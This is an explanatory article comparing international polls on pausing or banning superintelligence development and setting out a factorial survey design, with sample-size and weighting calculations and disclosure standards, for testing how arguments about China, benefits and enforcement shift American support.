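YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the US were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. But support for stopping AI development doesn't seem to follow the same divide.

In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted a pause, and the figure for every country surveyed was between 45.1% and 50.8%. The average for the three English-speaking countries was therefore within about 5 points of the average for France, Germany and Spain, and there may have been no gap.

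Continental Europeans also put regulating AI ahead of encouraging its development. In 2025, YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether effective regulation or encouraging development was more important. Between 55% and 73% chose regulation. American results on similar trade-offs range from 62% (Change Research) to 80% (Gallup and Fox), but the wording varies too much to conclude that Americans care more about rules. The European question wasn't about a pause either.

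The part of the claim about wealth is much harder to test. All six countries in Politico's poll are rich. Poland and Romania are poorer than the other five countries in YouGov's study and also had majorities for regulation, but they are still far richer than most of the world. Public First has surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media (2026), slightly more than one in three people named AI development as one of their main concerns for the coming five years. Worry about AI therefore isn't limited to rich countries, but this result doesn't show whether people in poorer countries want AI development to slow down.

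There is little polling to compare. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an inventory of survey questions, lists six questions about a six-month pause, from two countries, and five about banning superintelligence, all from one country. The inventory is incomplete, since pollsters in both the US and Britain had asked about such a ban by the end of 2023. A country missing from the list may therefore still have been polled.

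### Is a ban easier to support with less to lose?

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. People elsewhere might support a ban more readily because their countries would lose fewer jobs, less tax revenue and less influence.

Politico's poll provides little support for this. The results for the other five countries must average between about 46% and 50%, within about 2 points of the American 48%. The share who wanted to continue doesn't fit the claim well either. It was 40% among Trump voters and 28% among Harris voters, or about 34% for the two groups combined. Unless American nonvoters were much more enthusiastic, the highest national figure, 39.8%, came from another country, which has fewer leading AI companies to protect.

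The best evidence for the claim comes from questions about leadership. In 2024, Public First asked British adults to choose between responsible development and speed, in a question that named China. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports that they preferred responsible development by 43% to 39%. When the same firm gave Americans a similar choice, they preferred staying at the technological frontier by 43% to 35%. Americans may be less willing to choose caution when they are reminded that their country could lose its lead. However, this is only one pair of questions, and their wording may differ slightly. Britain is also an awkward test case because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

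There is also a reason to expect the opposite. If only Spain banned the development of superintelligence, it would give up little, but the ban would also achieve little because the companies closest to superintelligence would carry on elsewhere. Spaniards who understood this might see no point in a ban. To test the claim properly, a pollster would have to state which countries the ban covers and ask respondents what they think their own country would give up.

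### The missing evidence from China

China would be the best test of both claims, because it has leading AI companies and is neither English-speaking nor as rich as the US. The available surveys of Chinese opinion on AI don't settle whether people there want its development slowed. In a review for GovAI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the West. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, but is about military uses of AI. Neither provides a figure comparable to the American ones.

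Guessing the answer from how worried people are would be risky. Across the nine countries, respondents who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Apparently, fear of a technology can make people want their own side to have it.

Even if a poll in China asked directly about slowing AI development, the answers would be hard to interpret. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, so some respondents might hesitate to say that it should slow down. Foreign organizations generally have to use government-licensed survey firms, which may limit what they can ask. Online panels also tend to overrepresent young, educated city dwellers, who may be unusually keen on AI.

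A list experiment could reduce the first of these problems. The pollster gives half the sample three harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half gets the same three plus "AI development should slow down". If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40% agree with the added statement, though nobody has revealed their own view. But with 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be around 8 points, too wide to detect differences as small as those between the six countries in Politico's poll.

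## Designing a survey that would test the trade-offs

Polls on restricting AI usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap between two results could have several causes. Some questions also combine separate issues. In the Napolitan News Service question on regulation and China, the 43% who called light regulation the bigger risk may have doubted that strict rules would let China lead, or they may have believed it and still wanted strict rules. A pollster can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time within a single survey. The wordings suggested here are for American adults.

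### One proposal in one sentence

The survey should describe each proposal in one sentence that states what would stop, for how long, what would end the restriction and who would enforce it. Otherwise, respondents will fill in the missing details themselves. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises asking about one idea at a time, because answers to a two-part question are hard to interpret. A pause and a ban therefore need separate questions, whereas Data for Progress tested the Sanders–Casar proposals as a package.

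| Proposal | Wording |
|---|---|
| Pause | A federal agency would stop all work in the US to build superintelligence for two years, after which the work could restart. |
| Slowdown | A federal agency would limit how fast companies in the US can move toward building superintelligence, until Congress votes to lift the limit. |
| Conditional ban | A federal agency would stop all work in the US to build superintelligence until independent scientists broadly agree that people can control it. |
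| Permanent ban | A federal agency would stop all work in the US to build superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban. |

All four proposals cover the same AI development. If the pause applied to all advanced AI but the bans applied only to superintelligence, a difference in support could be due to either the scope or the length of the restriction.

Each respondent should judge only one proposal, chosen at random, because a pause may look moderate to someone who has just read about a permanent ban. In a 2003 Pew Research Center poll, 45% of people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage favored giving same-sex couples the legal rights of marriage through separate agreements, compared with 37% of those who had not.

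### Two definitions of superintelligence

A random half of respondents would read that superintelligence means "AI that would be far better than the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks". The other half would read "AI that would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks", which is close to the wording in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill. If support for a ban were much lower with the second definition, polls that use the first would overstate support for the bill.

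Neither definition describes superintelligence as hostile or predicts when it will arrive. Both are short, so it is worth asking a few people beforehand to explain the question in their own words. The survey should end by asking whether such AI already exists, since nearly a quarter of AIMS respondents thought it did.

### A range of answers

Respondents would first answer the main question, which offers a range of policies, and then judge a single proposal on its own. Comparing each person's two answers would show how many supporters of a ban would prefer a slowdown.

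The plainest version of the main question is:

> Some companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would be far better than the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks. Which of these comes closest to your view of what the US government should do about this work?
>
> - Stop it permanently
> - Stop it until independent scientists broadly agree that people can control superintelligence
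> - Let it continue, but more slowly than now
> - Let it continue at about its current speed
> - Speed it up
> - No opinion

Pew Research Center recommends offering no more than four or five choices, so the two-year pause appears only in the later question. A "no opinion" option is needed because many people haven't thought about these issues. In early 2026, 30% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they weren't sure how AI would affect US competition with China.

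People who take surveys on a screen tend to pick answers near the top. To offset this, the pollster can reverse the order of the five policies for a random half of respondents, keeping "no opinion" last. Shuffling the policies would make the scale confusing. Asking respondents to choose between policies, instead of whether they agree with one, also reduces agreement bias.

### Eight versions, with arguments on both sides

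The pollster can then add up to three pairs of sentences between the definition and the question.

| Topic | Added sentences |
|---|---|
| China | Opponents of limits say that China could take the lead in AI if the US holds back. Supporters say that the US and China could agree to hold back together. |
| Benefits | Opponents of limits say that they could delay new cancer treatments by two years. Supporters say that scientists could keep using today's AI to find treatments. |
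| Enforcement | Opponents of limits say that some developers would hide their work from the government. Supporters say that inspectors could check large data centers and fine violators. |

The survey randomly shows or omits each of the three pairs of arguments, which makes eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). One respondent in eight sees no arguments, and this group's answers are the best measure of what people think before a pollster briefs them.

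The benefits pair names a treatment and a delay because a specific drawback can affect answers far more than a vague one. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support was 43%. Nobody knows whether limits on AI would delay a cancer treatment by two years, so the wording presents the delay as a claim made by opponents of the limits.

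Every pair gives each side one sentence of similar length, so no argument goes unanswered. The New Majority poll left its argument about China without a reply. The survey software should randomize which side comes first and the order of the topics. Balanced pairs would probably change fewer minds than a one-sided political advertisement, so a pollster who wants to predict the effect of an advertising campaign would also need to test one-sided versions.

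The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is a good model for balancing the arguments. Respondents read about both benefits and risks before comparing rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and the three topics came in random order. But everyone read such a text, so the results can't show whether reading it changed any answers. Giving some respondents a version without arguments would make it possible to test this.

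### Interviewing people again

Three or four weeks later, about half the respondents should answer the plainest version of the question. For those who also saw that version the first time, comparing the two answers would show how stable people's views are. If people who had first read the argument about China still answered differently from those who hadn't, the argument's effect would have lasted beyond the first survey.

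Interviewing the same people about AI more than once is practical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed a sample of adults in early 2026 and reached 93% of them again that summer, 1,241 people in all. Its press release compared the totals for the two waves, but the full results also show how closely individuals' answers matched. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for views on new data centers nearby, where 1 would mean that people's answers ranked them in the same order both times.

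Some of that inconsistency probably reflected real changes of opinion, since opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the waves. If the waves were only a few weeks apart, opinions would have less time to change, so inconsistent answers would be better evidence of guessing.

### How many people to interview

Suppose 60% choose one of the two "stop" answers when the question doesn't mention China, and the pollster wants to detect a fall to 50% when it does. By the usual standard, the survey should have only a 5% chance of finding an effect if mentioning China has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power.

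A common formula for the number of people per version is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. For support levels of 60% and 50%, this gives 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the pollster needs about 390 people per version. YouGov's 2023 experiment on the six-month pause had about 333 per version, slightly too few even for a 10-point effect.

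Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 people per version. Detecting a fall half that size takes roughly four times as many, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

### Why eight versions don't need eight large samples

Testing each of the three topics in a separate experiment able to detect a 5-point fall would take about 9,180 people (3 × 2 × 1,530). A factorial design, which tests all eight combinations of the topics in one experiment, needs only 3,060. Four of the eight versions mention China and four don't, so half of all respondents are on each side of that comparison. The same is true of benefits and enforcement. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this point in the 1930s, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) recount in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*.

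*Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) analyzes an experiment in which a researcher emailed 96 California lawyers asking for help with a drunk-driving charge, and varied the sender's apparent race, gender and income. Only 12 lawyers received each of the eight combinations, but the comparison by race used all 96. Of the 48 emails with a typically white name, 38% got a reply, compared with 19% of the 48 with a typically Black name.

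The invented results below show the calculation for the AI survey.

| China | Benefits | Enforcement | Chose a "stop" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 62% |
| No | No | Yes | 62% |
| No | Yes | No | 58% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 58% |
| Yes | No | No | 52% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 48% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 52% |

Average support is 60% across the four versions that don't mention China and 52% across the four that do, so mentioning China lowers support by 8 points. By the same calculation, mentioning benefits lowers support by 4 points and mentioning enforcement raises it by 2. Adding the two definitions of superintelligence as a fourth factor would not increase the number of respondents needed for these comparisons.

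However, the 8-point effect is an average. Mentioning China lowers support by 10 points when the question doesn't cover enforcement and by 6 points when it does. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it would matter to anyone who thinks inspections could reassure voters who are worried about China. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12,240 people, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect, because each of the two effects is estimated from only half the sample and comparing them combines their uncertainty.

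Ignoring interactions can be misleading. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 27 factorial experiments from leading economics journals. In 19 of them, the researchers had left out interactions, and more than half of those experiments' results lost statistical significance once the reviewers included the interactions. A pollster should therefore describe the 8 points as an average over versions, and separately report how the China-only version compares with the plainest one.

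### What weighting adds

These sample sizes apply only if every respondent is weighted equally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer AI survey, and a survey with the same design effect would need 1.67 times as many respondents.

| Fall to detect | People per version, two versions | Total for the factorial design | Total after weighting | Three separate experiments, after weighting |
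|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 390 | 780 | About 1,300 | About 3,900 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 3,060 | About 5,100 | About 15,300 |

Existing polls suggest that mentioning China lowers support by about 10 to 16 points, so 1,300 people might be enough to confirm that effect. The effects of mentioning benefits and enforcement may be smaller, so 5,100 is a better target. Each of the eight versions would then have roughly 640 respondents, just about enough to detect a 10-point difference between any two.

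Better sampling and weighting can reduce the total. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), for its June survey on AI leadership, reports that the center trimmed extreme weights to limit the loss of precision. The survey's margin of error of 1.8 points on 3,488 interviews implies a design effect of about 1.2, which would cut the total from 5,100 to about 3,700.

A survey may not need weights to test whether a wording has an effect. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) found in *Worth Weighting?* that unweighted comparisons were often sufficient in broadly representative online samples and avoided a substantial loss of statistical power. But weighted and unweighted comparisons can give different answers if the wording affects some groups much more than others. That is a real possibility here, since the questions about China in the New Majority poll moved older voters far more than young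 ones. It would be safest to publish both comparisons and use weights for any claim about how many Americans support a policy.

A pollster who can't afford 5,100 interviews could ask everyone the plainest version first and a randomly chosen version later. Respondents who saw the plainest version both times would be the comparison group that the New Majority poll lacked. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with substantially more precision. However, Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw note in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* that this study was the only empirical support for the approach when they set out to replicate part of it.

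### What to publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets disclosure rules for its members. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists 12 items to release with any results, including the sponsor, the exact wording, and any earlier material that might have influenced the answers. Pollsters using an opt-in sample may give a margin of error only if they explain in detail the statistical model behind it.

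Following these rules doesn't make a poll good, and AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* doesn't judge the quality of the methods its members disclose. The rules require the wording of questions "from which results are reported", so a sponsor could arguably test eight versions of a question, release the most favorable one and still comply with that requirement. Publishing every version would prevent this.

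The raw answers are also valuable because readers could use them to count how many people hold two views at once, instead of working out a minimum from the totals. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), members should share anonymized data on request, though they may wait up to a year.

A pollster running this survey should publish:

- the full wording of every question, definition and argument
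- the order of the questions, and what the software rotated or reversed (the topline in Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) prints these instructions beside each question)
- all the answer options, with the percentage for each, including "no opinion"
- the sponsor, the original source of the money and the firm that did the interviews
- how the firm recruited and weighted the sample, with the design effect
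- every version tested, with its result and the number of people who saw it
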